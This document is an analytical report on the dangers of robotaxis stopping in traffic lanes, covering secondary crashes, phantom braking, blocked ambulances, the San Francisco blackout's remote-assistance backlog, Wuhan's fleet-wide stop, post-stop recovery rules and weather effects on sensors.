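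Researchers have studied crashes into stopped human-driven vehicles for decades. The evidence on emergency crews is mostly individual cases, and there is very little on stranded passengers.

### Crashes into stopped vehicles

In *Frequency and Cost of Crashes, Fatalities, and Injuries Involving Disabled Vehicles*, Spicer and colleagues (2021) estimated from US crash records that crashes involving disabled vehicles killed more than 500 people a year and injured about 14,000 between 2016 and 2018. Those deaths were roughly 1.5% of all US road deaths in that period. Crash records leave out breakdowns that end without a crash, so they can't be used to estimate how dangerous a single breakdown is.

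Estimates differ on how often one crash leads to another, known as a secondary crash. Raub's *Occurrence of Secondary Crashes on Urban Arterial Roadways* (1997) counted crashes that happened soon after an earlier one and close to it, and concluded that more than 15% of all crashes might be secondary. *Secondary Accident Rates on Los Angeles Freeways* (Moore, Giuliano and Cho, 2004) looked for crashes in the queue caused by the first crash, and found only about 1.5 to 3 for every 100 first crashes. Much of the gap probably comes from the definitions, since Raub's can include crashes that happened close together by coincidence.

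The danger also depends on how long the blockage lasts. On an Indiana expressway, Karlaftis and colleagues (1999) found that the odds of a secondary crash rose by about 2.8% for each extra minute the first crash remained a hazard. At that rate, the odds would be about 2.3 times as high after half an hour. But a crash also brings debris, long queues and distracted drivers, so the figure may not apply to a single stopped robotaxi.

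Some English motorways are a closer comparison, because their hard shoulder has become an ordinary lane and more broken-down vehicles stop in live traffic. In a 2020 review, the UK Department for Transport found a higher risk of collisions between moving and stopped vehicles on these roads than on conventional motorways. It also found lower risks of some other collisions, and overall judged the roads at least as safe in most ways. Driverless cars could follow the same pattern, with more crashes into stopped cars but fewer crashes in total.

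None of these studies covers driverless cars. Robotaxis do much of their driving on city streets, where a crash into a stopped car is usually less severe than on a motorway. But they sometimes stop where a human driver would have carried on or rolled to the kerb. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes a power outage in which robotaxis stopped abruptly and forced drivers to swerve around them. In another case, robotaxis that had stopped in severe weather blocked other drivers' view of the road ahead.

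### Braking for no reason

Drivers are most likely to be surprised when the car in front brakes hard on a clear road. Engineers call this *phantom braking* or *ghost braking*, and a false alarm from a monitor can cause it.

Suppose a driverless car and the car behind it are both travelling at 15 m/s (34 mph), 22.5 metres apart. The driver behind takes two seconds to react and then brakes at 8 m/s². If the driverless car also brakes at 8 m/s², the car behind hits it at almost 25 mph. If the driverless car brakes at only 4 m/s², the normal limit in the UN motorway rules, the car behind stops with more than 6 metres to spare. Gentler braking removes much of the danger of a false alarm, but the car takes longer to stop when the alarm is real.

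*Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) found ghost braking among the problems in California's disengagement reports, which companies file when a test car leaves automated mode. The analysis grouped the reports by their wording, so it can't show how often the braking led to a crash. At its National AV Safety Forum, NHTSA listed cars "stopping in-lane for no apparent reason" among the "odd and annoying behaviors" it distinguished from "genuinely unsafe" ones. The milder label may fit a gentle stop on an empty street, but it doesn't fit a hard stop with another car close behind.

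Rear-end collisions make up a large share of reported driverless car crashes. They accounted for most of the crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars before the Tempe crash. Boggs, Wali and Khattak (2020), in *Exploratory Analysis of Automated Vehicle Crashes in California*, studied 113 crashes and found that about six in ten were rear-end collisions, compared with about three in ten of all crashes that US police record.

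Driverless cars can have a high share of rear-end crashes even if drivers don't hit them from behind more often. Suppose a fleet of human-driven cars has 100 crashes, and in 30 of them another vehicle hits the fleet's car from behind. An automated fleet avoids 50 of the other 70 crashes but none of those 30. Rear-end crashes now make up 60% of its 50 crashes, although their number hasn't changed. Companies also have to report minor bumps that human drivers may never mention to the police.

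Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes of automated cars. These reports can show that a robotaxi was stationary when another vehicle hit it from behind, but they don't always show why it had stopped. It may have been waiting at a red light, letting out a passenger, braking for a shadow or performing a minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) after losing a sensor. The written description may give the reason, but companies can ask NHTSA to keep parts of it confidential. A total of rear-end crashes from these reports therefore can't measure the danger of stopping after a failure, because it may also include crashes during ordinary stops, such as those at red lights.

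### Blocking emergency crews

In an open letter of 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) told developers it had found "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other first responders. Cars had driven into emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. NHTSA called this a functional insufficiency and rejected the excuse that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases".

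The letter gave no count of incidents and, as Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) points out, named no companies or specific cases. It covers two opposite problems. A car that drives past flares into a fire scene is not cautious enough, while a car that freezes in front of an ambulance may be too cautious or may be unable to work out how to get out of the way. If developers solved the first problem by making cars stop whenever they detect flashing lights, they could make the second worse.

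Cities had complained about both problems for years. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) reports that San Francisco's emergency services recorded at least 55 cases of interference by robotaxis, which the fire department later raised to 74. Nobody had definitively shown that any of these cases harmed a person, but they delayed and distracted emergency crews. In March 2026, officials from San Francisco and Austin testified about continuing problems (Moon, 2026, *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*).

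The best-known case happened in Austin, Texas, on 1 March 2026, after a gunman opened fire outside a bar. The Austin Chronicle reports that the first emergency call came at 1:58 am. About eight minutes later, a Waymo robotaxi stopped in the middle of Nueces Street and blocked an ambulance on its way to the victims. The ambulance took another route.

Accounts differ on how long the car blocked the street. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) puts it at about a minute, while Moon gives a few minutes. An Austin news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *More robotaxi safety issues* (2026) says the car sat across the road for nearly a minute before a police officer could climb into the front seat and move it. None of these times measures the ambulance's delay, which depends on how much longer the other route took. Emergency medical officials said the incident did not affect any patient's outcome. As many as five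 driverless cars froze near the scene.

It is also unclear whether the Austin car was performing an MRM. Axios reports that it was on its way to collect a passenger. A planner that finds no acceptable path may hold the car still, even though no part has failed and no fallback has begun. The distinction matters because a working car could back up or pull aside to let an ambulance pass, while a car with failed steering has to wait for someone to move it.

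Similar cases followed. Claims Journal cites local reports that in late May a Waymo in Dallas partly blocked the route of fire trucks heading to a burning apartment building. *Austin Waymo Forces Stand Off With Fire Truck* (AutoSpies, 2026), which relies on a hotel guest's video, reports that an empty Waymo held up an Austin fire engine trying to turn into a hotel driveway on 14 September.

Some newer cars may be harder to move. The police officer in Austin could drive the Waymo away because it had a steering wheel and pedals, which Tesla's Cybercab lacks. Jalopnik's *Tesla Cybercab's Touchscreen Is Already Proving To Be A Problem* reports that first responders have to move a Cybercab with its touchscreen or ask Tesla for help. An Austin fire captain who had seen the car during training doubted that the screen would always work if it was cracked or had no power, or if the person using it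 had gloves or dirty hands. Jalopnik knew of no case in which a Cybercab had blocked a crew.

### What followed the letter

In its letter, NHTSA promised to meet with developers by the end of July to hear their solutions. The letter set no deadline for fixing the problem, though some news reports described the July date as one. It also specified no penalties (Popa, 2026, *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*). Neither NHTSA nor the companies appear to have published the proposed solutions.

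On 30 July, NHTSA announced a package of policies on automated vehicles. It included a request for public comments on new federal guidance covering emergency responders, remote assistance and what a car should do after a crash, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). A bill introduced in Congress would require companies to provide emergency hotlines and first-responder training, according to KQED's *'Waymo' Coordination Needed* (2026). Mondaq reports that the bill would also require *geofencing*, which means keeping cars out of a marked area such as the streets around a fire.

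Texas will require emergency response plans (EMS1, *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents*, 2026). California will fine companies whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, 2026). A blockage like the one in Austin would be much shorter than California's limit.

The clearest technical change came in November 2026, when Waymo announced two recalls covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). One concerned intersections where police direct traffic by hand. *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (AutoSpies, 2026) describes the crash behind it, citing Waymo's filing. On 8 May, a robotaxi stopped when an officer signalled it to. Passing traffic then briefly hid the officer. The intersection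 looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

As in Tempe and San Francisco, the software failed to use something the car had detected moments before. Waymo's car apparently stopped acting on an instruction once it could no longer detect the person who had given it. The recall also shows that software must determine when a car near an emergency scene should stay stopped, as well as when it should get out of the way. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

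The other recall concerned cars that drove into closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy. California had barred the company from the state's freeways on 11 November. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before they can return. Most of the evidence behind that order is about cars that failed to stop or keep out, so it is of little use for judging the danger of a stopped one.

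### Passengers in a stopped car

A passenger in a car that has stopped in a fast lane may be hit by another vehicle if they stay inside, but getting out may mean walking across moving traffic. Britain's Highway Code advises people who break down on a motorway to leave by the doors furthest from the traffic and wait well away from it, but this assumes the vehicle has reached a place where they can do so. Otherwise, they should keep their seat belts on.

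A human driver can help passengers decide whether to stay in the car or get out, or can try to roll it a few metres further. In a robotaxi, passengers depend on instructions from the car or from remote staff, who may see little of the traffic approaching from behind. The choice is harder for someone who uses a wheelchair or can't see the road. Tandon and colleagues recommend that cars communicate in several ways, such as sound or touch for blind passengers and simple instructions for people with cognitive disabilities.

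Evidence of harm is scarce. In *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, Potter mentions a passenger who reported being stuck for 50 minutes behind a cluster of Waymos, but the wait doesn't show that the passenger was in danger. Someone who leaves a stopped robotaxi and gets hurt further along the road might not appear in its crash record, so the lack of known injuries is only weak evidence that this danger is small.

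### Why a list of incidents gives no rate

Tandon and colleagues collected 11 publicly documented cases and sorted them by which part of the driving system seemed to fail. They put seven of the cases in two categories each.

| Type of failure | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Control and planning | 3 | Robotaxis repeatedly made unplanned stops in San Francisco traffic lanes |
| Perception and control | 2 | A car drove away from police officers who had stopped it |
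| Perception and planning | 2 | The robotaxi in Austin blocked an ambulance |
| Control | 2 | A car that police had stopped for driving without headlights briefly moved off again |
| Planning | 1 | Robotaxis pulled over in severe weather and partly blocked traffic |
| Perception | 1 | Cars drove through emergency scenes and into downed wires |

The collection shows that stopping can go wrong in many ways and that better object detection alone won't fix all of them. But its categories are only informed guesses, because Tandon and colleagues worked from news reports, court papers and public hearings, without the kind of vehicle data the NTSB needed to explain the Tempe crash. For example, the collection lists Cruise's pedestrian dragging under perception and control, although Exponent found that the software also wrongly decided to pull over, which sounds more like a planning failure.

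The table also cannot show which type of failure is most common. One of the 11 cases involves a delivery robot, and some entries repeat claims made at a hearing. One entry covers a single event, while another covers an unknown number of stops over many months. Reporters are more likely to write about a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance at a mass shooting than about one that blocks a van. Tandon and colleagues say that their sample is small and that no central system collects such reports.

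Even a complete list would need a measure of how much the cars drive. Off the Kuff's source lists 113 Waymo crashes in Austin since June 2025, compared with 24 for Avride, 20 for Tesla and two for Zoox. But Waymo has a much larger fleet, so these counts don't show how the companies rank on safety. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added cars, even though its crash rate per million miles was falling.

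Austin's records have a similar gap. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that the city had logged 230 issues with self-driving cars by March 2026 and that accidents were rare. In a quarter of the incidents reported between July 2023 and June 2026, a car blocked traffic or ignored police directions. That share doesn't show how often such incidents happened per mile driven.

### The operators' reply

Operators argue that these incidents are rare and that their cars prevent far more harm than they cause. According to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026), Waymo claims that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries than human-driven vehicles. If these figures are right, stopped cars would have to cause a great deal of unrecorded harm to cancel the benefit, and the known cases don't suggest that they do.

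However, crash figures don't cover the complaint about emergency crews, because a death caused by a late ambulance doesn't count as a crash. The figures may also leave out a collision between two cars that swerve around a robotaxi, if neither touches it and nobody tells the operator. And as the English motorways show, the overall risk can be lower even when the risk of one kind of crash is higher.

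Companies also point to their work with first responders. Waymo met with San Antonio's police and fire departments in late 2025, and The Texas Tribune reports that both have been trained to redirect a driverless car, deal with one that doesn't respond and contact the company. In Austin, Waymo briefed officials privately but declined to attend a public meeting about the blocked ambulance, according to Axios. Zoox says it has also worked with Austin's first responders on training.

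Training helps crews once a car is in the way, but using it adds a task during an emergency. It also depends on the company answering the phone. During San Francisco's blackout in December 2025, emergency staff waited on hold for 53 minutes in at least one case, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

Cars that recognise a police officer's gestures would reduce this work. Tandon and colleagues cite a system that recognised traffic controllers' gestures almost 97% of the time and took about 0.6 seconds to decide. Researchers tested it under controlled conditions with a limited set of gestures, so it may do worse in smoke or when a fire engine partly hides the officer. Waymo's crash in May shows that a car also has to remember a gesture after recognising it.

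### What a fair comparison would need

To compare stops after a failure fairly with breakdowns of human-driven cars on the same kinds of road, regulators would need a record of every unplanned stop in a traffic lane, including those that caused no trouble. For each stop, the operator would have to record the reason, the place, the speed of the traffic, how long the car stayed, and whether anyone hit the car, swerved around it or got out into traffic. The operator would also have to report how many miles the fleet had driven.

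No figure shows how often human drivers block emergency crews, so it is unclear whether robotaxis do it more. Suppose robotaxis drive 1% of the miles in a city and block 50 ambulances in a year. Human drivers, who drive the other 99%, would have the same rate per mile if they blocked 99 × 50 = 4,950. If they blocked 10,000, the robotaxi rate would be about half the human rate, but if they blocked 1,000, it would be about five times the human rate. A city that records only the ambulances blocked by robotaxis can't tell which rate is higher. Ambulance crews could supply the missing number by recording every vehicle that blocks them and for how long, whether or not it has a driver.

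## What happens when many cars stop at once, and how do they get moving again?

When a robotaxi stops because its software can't determine how to proceed, it usually blocks one lane briefly until a person working remotely helps it. Companies call this *remote assistance*. The assistant usually doesn't steer, but describes the situation or suggests a path, and the car then drives itself away. This is a sensible fallback for one car, but it works for a fleet only if few cars need help at once.

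Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars, and each needs one minute of help every 100 minutes. If the cars run into trouble independently, about ten need help at any moment, and 20 assistants will almost always be enough. But the cars run the same software, drive on the same streets, use the same mobile networks and send their requests to the same assistants. If half of them meet the same unfamiliar situation within a few minutes, those 20 assistants get 500 requests. This resembles a common-cause failure, except that no part has to break. The cars can block a city's junctions even when each one does what its designers intended.

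### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. According to Smart Cities Dive (2025), the outage began at 1:09 pm and peaked two hours later. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that traffic lights went dark across much of the city, where Waymo operated about 1,000 robotaxis.

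Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a car may also ask remote assistance to confirm that its choice is safe. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when it had far fewer cars. Its fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but confirmation requests rose so sharply that a backlog formed, and some cars stood at junctions while they waited for an answer.

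The city's Board of Supervisors held a hearing on the blackout in March 2026. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo manager, said that the cars had coped with the early stages but that requests had overloaded the system by the evening, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Waymo's data showed 1,593 stoppages of at least two minutes each in the affected area (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). That is about one long stop for every four or five dark signals crossed, although some cars may have stopped elsewhere, such as behind another robotaxi.

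The county's transport authority writes that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled (SFCTA, 2026), but that seems to be the number of stoppages, not cars. Waymo told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 of its cars entered the outage area between noon and 11 pm, so some must have stopped more than once.

People had to retrieve Waymos by hand at least 63 times. SFCTA attributes at least two of these retrievals to first responders. But Mary Ellen Carroll, the head of the city's emergency department, told the hearing that city crews had moved many of the cars. Her staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. One robotaxi delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and another blocked firefighters on their way to the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

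Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it on Sunday afternoon. It told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in groups. Waymo says it did this because the outage continued and officials were urging people to stay off the streets. Mayor Daniel Lurie says that after hearing the cars were blocking emergency vehicles, he called Waymo's chief executive and asked for them to be taken off the road. Both accounts could be true, but the mayor's suggests that Waymo would have waited longer without his call.

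Waymo later changed its software so that it can tell the whole fleet about a regional outage. Jain said that cars with this information don't need to contact remote assistance at dark signals. This should prevent the same backlog, but it also removes a safety check. Outsiders can't judge how much protection the check gave, because Waymo hasn't published how often an assistant told a car not to cross. Waymo may also have difficulty getting the outage message to cars if the blackout disrupts mobile networks.

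### How a backlog grows

Suppose 70 assistants each answer one request a minute, and the cars send 100 requests a minute. The backlog grows by 100 − 70 = 30 requests a minute and reaches 600 after 20 minutes. A car that sends a request at that point waits about 8.6 minutes (600 ÷ 70) for the assistants to answer the 600 requests ahead of it.

In less than five minutes, the backlog reaches 140 requests and the wait passes two minutes, the threshold for a stoppage in Waymo's data. If the surge ends after 20 minutes and the cars then send only 50 requests a minute, the assistants reduce the backlog by 20 a minute and need another half an hour to clear the 600 requests still waiting.

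Small changes in demand make a large difference when a service is close to its limit. If new software removed 30% of the requests, the 70 assistants could just keep up. Without that reduction, and with half the assistants busy with cars in other cities, the backlog would grow by 65 requests a minute and reach 650 after ten minutes. A new request would then wait almost 19 minutes.

The number 70 is realistic. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time as of 17 February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one assistant for about 43 cars. However, the statement came two months after the blackout and doesn't give the number on duty that evening.

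A hundred requests a minute is almost certainly too high for San Francisco. Even if the cars had sent a request at each of the 7,000 dark signals, they would have averaged only about 19 a minute over six hours. Seventy free assistants could easily have handled that if they answered each request within a minute. But the requests may have come in short bursts or taken much longer than a minute to answer, or far fewer than 70 assistants may have been free. Waymo refused to tell the hearing how many remote staff it has per car or how long the stopped cars blocked traffic.

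The calculation also leaves out two opposing effects. A car that is already waiting usually sends no new requests, so the backlog in a real fleet would level off. But a waiting car can block other robotaxis, which may then ask for help even though they could have crossed the junction on their own.

### What remote assistants can and cannot do

Waymo's remote assistants respond when a car requests help rather than watching it continuously, and the automated driving system (ADS) can reject their advice. About half of them work in the Philippines. According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), only a special response team in the United States could move a stopped car. Waymo counts this team among the 70 assistants, so fewer people can clear a blocked junction than can respond to a request.

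Critics of overseas assistants often point to *latency*, the time a signal takes to travel between the car and the assistant. Waymo reports a median of 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. A car travelling at 15 m/s covers almost 4 metres in 250 milliseconds, which would matter if the assistant were steering. For a car stopped at a dark traffic light, an 8.6-minute wait is about 2,000 times as long as the 250-millisecond latency.

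It is unclear how much the companies rely on these assistants. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, reports that seven US companies answered a list of questions but all refused to disclose how often their assistants intervene. Tesla said its assistants can also drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph.

The companies told Markey's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. But the NTSB found that a Waymo had illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after an assistant gave the car incorrect information. More staff would shorten the queue in a blackout, but they would have to give correct answers under pressure in a situation few of them had seen before.

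### Bad software or bad management?

Koopman, the safety engineer who analysed the Cruise crash, told Fortune that Waymo's trouble during the blackout was an "operational management failure" and did not appear to be a software failure in the cars. He said that Waymo could not help so many cars at once and should have suspended service as soon as the cars began to have trouble.

Waymo told the hearing that it wanted riders to reach their destinations, so it did not immediately cancel trips and pause service. That is a good reason to finish trips already under way, since a passenger left on a dark street may also be in danger, but it doesn't explain why Waymo would start new ones. If it had stopped accepting rides in the affected area early that afternoon, fewer cars would have reached dark traffic signals that evening.

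Koopman's distinction between software and management is less clear than it sounds. Waymo's managers had kept a confirmation rule from when the fleet was small, and its engineers fixed part of the problem by changing the software. The rule was reasonable for one car, but it was a mistake to keep it without checking how many requests a large fleet would send in a blackout.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith argues that the blackout shows why the minimal risk condition (MRC) needs the minimum standard he has proposed. He considers a car Level 4 if it can keep moving safely or reach an MRC while it waits for help. If it pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not, Level 3 is arguably the better description. His objection concerns the cars that did not get through dark signals, so Waymo would not address it by replying that its cars crossed thousands of them.

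Before Waymo explained the stops, Smith also suggested three possible causes: the cars might have lost their connection, they might have rejected every suggestion from the assistants, or Waymo might have managed the queue badly. Several other experts told Axios they suspected a loss of mobile service. Waymo's account supports the view that the queue was overloaded, but it doesn't show whether Waymo managed it badly.

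The order of the queue matters because, as Smith noticed, some robotaxis were blocking others. If car A can't move until car B does, but B's request is 300 places behind A's, an assistant who answers A first can't get it moving. At 70 requests a minute, B waits over four minutes longer than A for an answer. An operator that treats each car as a separate case may keep answering cars that are still blocked. Waymo told the hearing that it had since created a system for ranking problems by priority.

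The critics broadly agree that Waymo should have prepared for a power outage. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal safety regulator, told Axios that "California loses power all the time". In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), she calls for federal rules requiring backup remote operations. Koopman says regulators should demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake, which could be much worse because it could damage roads and phone networks as well as traffic lights, just when ambulances most needed the streets.

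### Fleet-wide stops since the blackout

On 4 July 2026, traffic came to a standstill as crowds left San Francisco's waterfront after a fireworks show at the Golden Gate Bridge. Dozens of Waymos got stuck, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026), though Clark (2026), in *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*, puts the number at around a dozen. Some stood still for so long that their batteries ran out, and tow trucks had to take them away.

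An electric car uses little energy to stand still, but a robotaxi also has to power its computers and sensors. A minimal risk condition (MRC) is supposed to be stable, yet a car that waits in one for hours can run its battery too low to drive away. At that point, neither an answer from remote assistance nor a clear road will get it moving. A car could avoid this by leaving for a charger, or at least a parking space, while it still has enough energy.

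SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) describes another case of robotaxis holding one another up. A line of robotaxis waited behind a disabled Waymo instead of driving around it, and human drivers queued behind them until they realised that the line wasn't going to move.

Waymo blamed "extreme traffic congestion". Many people in the area also reported losing phone service, though it is unclear whether the cars lost their connection too. The software change after the blackout was designed for dark traffic lights, so it would have made little difference. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that Lurie then asked the state for standards covering robotaxis during major events and emergencies. In November, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again when a storm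 flooded streets and several cars got stuck (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

The most dangerous fleet-wide stop so far may have been in Wuhan, China. On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 Baidu robotaxis stopped because of what police called a "system malfunction". The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) reports that some were in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with fast traffic passing on both sides. The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to get out. The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* cites local media reports that people stayed in the cars for nearly two hours. Police reported no injuries.

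The cause is still uncertain. A commentary, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), claims that the cars stopped where they were because they lost contact with Baidu's cloud computers, and that several drivers then rear-ended stopped cars. One passenger said customer service had blamed a network fault. But Baidu had not published a cause by early September, when FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that some of the cars had returned to Wuhan's outer districts. If the commentary is right, Wuhan is a clearer example than San Francisco of a fallback that suits one car but not a fleet, because stopping might be reasonable for a single car that loses its connection, but in Wuhan all the cars lost theirs at once.

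Automatic safety rules have also stopped trading in many shares at once. US exchanges halt trading in a share for five minutes if its price moves too far from its recent average, so that traders can check whether the price makes sense. When the market opened on 24 August 2015, prices fell sharply, and the exchanges halted trading almost 1,300 times in 471 shares and funds, by the US market regulator's count. Many of the funds held baskets of shares. Traders normally keep such a fund's price close to the value of its shares, but they couldn't work out that value reliably while some of the shares weren't trading. Some traders withdrew, and the prices of some funds fell far below the value of their shares, which triggered more halts. One halt could therefore help to cause another, much as one stopped robotaxi can hold up the next.

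Unlike an exchange, which can try to restart trading after a fixed time, a robotaxi can't safely restart on a timer, because the road ahead may still be blocked or the car still faulty.

### How a stopped car gets moving again

Most research on minimal risk manoeuvres (MRMs) only covers events up to the point where the car stops. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, study what should happen next. They list nearly 30 reasons why a car might perform an MRM and sort them into three groups. In the first, something such as a crash, a power failure, a lost radio connection or flooding prevents the car from driving normally within its operational design domain (ODD). In the second, the car reaches the limit of its ODD. The third covers events that the designers did not expect or considered too unlikely to plan for.

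What has to change before the car can leave depends on why it stopped. A car stopped by heavy rain may only need to wait, but waiting won't fix a failed steering motor. European Union rules allow a fully automated car to leave its minimal risk condition (MRC) only after its own checks, a human operator or both have confirmed that the cause is gone. Kröger and Brettin call this the *health check*. ISO 23793-1 is stricter because it always requires a person to be involved.

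If the car passes, the remote operator can let it rejoin traffic. If it fails, the operator must either leave it where it is or let it "limp" slowly to a better place, depending on where it has stopped.

| Where the car stopped | What the operator should consider |
|---|---|
| Motorway lane | Moving has high priority. A faulty car may be able to limp to the shoulder, and a working one may be able to continue |
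| Motorway shoulder | Staying is usually the least risky choice, even for some cars that could drive on, because rejoining fast traffic is dangerous |
| City traffic lane | The car should leave the lane if it can do so without adding risk, but there is less danger in staying than on a motorway |
| Side of a city street | There is usually time to arrange a repair or wait for the cause to pass |

Moving a damaged car can make its position worse. The connection could fail halfway through, or the car could swerve into a faster lane. Other drivers may also have got used to the stopped car and be surprised when it moves. Kröger and Brettin conclude that an operator may have to choose between two unacceptable risks. They suggest that a car should perhaps not drive on roads where its MRM would leave it in such a position, even if it can handle those roads when everything works.

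The approach was tested on five of the causes in two brainstorming sessions with up to eight experts. For each cause, the group drew a tree of yes-or-no questions that led to different outcomes. In most cases, the car could safely start a minimal risk maneuver (MRM) and reach a minimal risk condition (MRC). The trees show how many things an operator has to find out before making a choice. Much of that information comes from the car's own sensors, which may be what failed. The trees don't include probabilities, so they can't show how often an operator would face a difficult choice.

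The regulations cover little of this. Kröger and Brettin found no instructions for getting a car off the road when its fault persists, or for handling a partial fault, such as the loss of a backup power supply. EU rules leave the procedure to the manufacturer's manual. Germany expects the operator to approve a manoeuvre that the car proposes, or to suggest another if the car asks for one. In Switzerland, only a driver at the scene may move a car that can't leave its minimal risk condition (MRC) by itself.

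Kröger and Brettin limit their study to privately used cars and mention fleets only briefly, noting that a road shoulder may not have room for several stopped vehicles. Cars in a fleet would also have to queue for the health check. Suppose 100 cars stop and ten operators each take five minutes to check a car. The last car can't leave for 50 minutes, even if the problem lasted only a few seconds. Automatic checks would shorten the wait, but they could release 100 cars at once into traffic that still wasn't moving.

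### When the connection fails too

Several companies told Markey's office that a car which can't reach remote assistance in time is often designed to seek a minimal risk condition (MRC), typically at the side of the road. The car has to do this by itself, even though it may have requested assistance because its software couldn't determine how to proceed.

Brettin and colleagues examine a harder case, in which the connection fails while a remote assistant is guiding the car outside its ODD, for example through roadworks. The ADS may not be able to perform a proper MRM, because it wasn't designed to drive there. The car might brake as hard as it can or run into a construction worker. They consider it almost impossible to guarantee a sufficiently reliable connection, so they propose allowing remote operation only where the car can complete an MRM on its own, using a system built for that purpose.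 This would make remote help unavailable in some of the places where cars need it most, but it would prevent an assistant from leading a car somewhere it couldn't stop safely by itself.

A draft Chinese standard completed in June 2026 similarly requires the ADS to control the car sensibly with its own equipment when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, according to 凤凰网. If a connection problem caused the stop in Wuhan, cars that met this requirement might have pulled over instead of stopping in the middle lane.

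A second mobile network would help if only one company's network failed. But in a long blackout both could lose power, and after a fireworks show the crowd could overload both. Koopman told ABC7 San Francisco that a car without communications can't get help and is stuck. Under ISO 23793-1, even a fully working car would then need someone to reach it in person before it could resume its trip.

Sending people to each car is slow. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, which summarises an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, cites an estimate by Cummings that each blockage takes about 20 minutes to resolve. At that rate, 20 crews could clear 60 cars an hour, and 800 cars would take them more than 13 hours, not counting the crews' time in traffic.

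## How fast can a car safely drive when its sensors cannot see far?

Fog, heavy rain and glare shorten the distance at which a driverless car can recognise something in its path. If the car slows down enough, it can still brake in time, and it may be able to keep driving instead of stopping in a traffic lane to wait for help. Its safe speed depends on how far ahead it can reliably recognise a hazard, how quickly it reacts and how hard it can brake.

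### How weather affects each sensor

Radar works much like lidar, but with radio waves instead of laser pulses. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) reviews how cameras, lidar and radar degrade. The table lists the main effects of weather and dirt.

| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | Contrast fades with distance | Droplets weaken the pulse and send back false points from close by | Little effect in the air, but water can collect on the cover |
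| Heavy rain | Drops on the lens bend and blur the image | Drops scatter the pulse | Drops weaken the signal and add false echoes at short range |
| Snow | Flakes hide objects, and snow covers the lens | Flakes appear as false points, and snow covers the window | Wet snow or ice on the cover weakens the signal |
| Dust | Contrast fades, as in fog | Dust scatters the pulse | Dust on the cover weakens the signal |
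| Low sun | Bright light swamps part of the image | Sunlight adds noise | No direct effect |
| Mud or ice on the sensor | Blocks or blurs the view | Blocks the pulse | Weakens the signal |

Fog droplets scatter light out of its path. The share of an object's light that still reaches a camera directly is e^(−β*x*), where *x* is the distance in metres and β measures the density of the fog. The droplets also scatter other light into the lens, which adds a grey haze to the image. *Visibility* usually means the distance at which an object's contrast drops to 5% of its value in clear air. If the visibility is 50 metres, β is about 0.06 per metre.

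A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice, so its strength falls as e^(−2β*x*). At 50 metres in this fog, the lidar gets back 0.25% of the light it would get in clear air, while the camera keeps 5% of the contrast.

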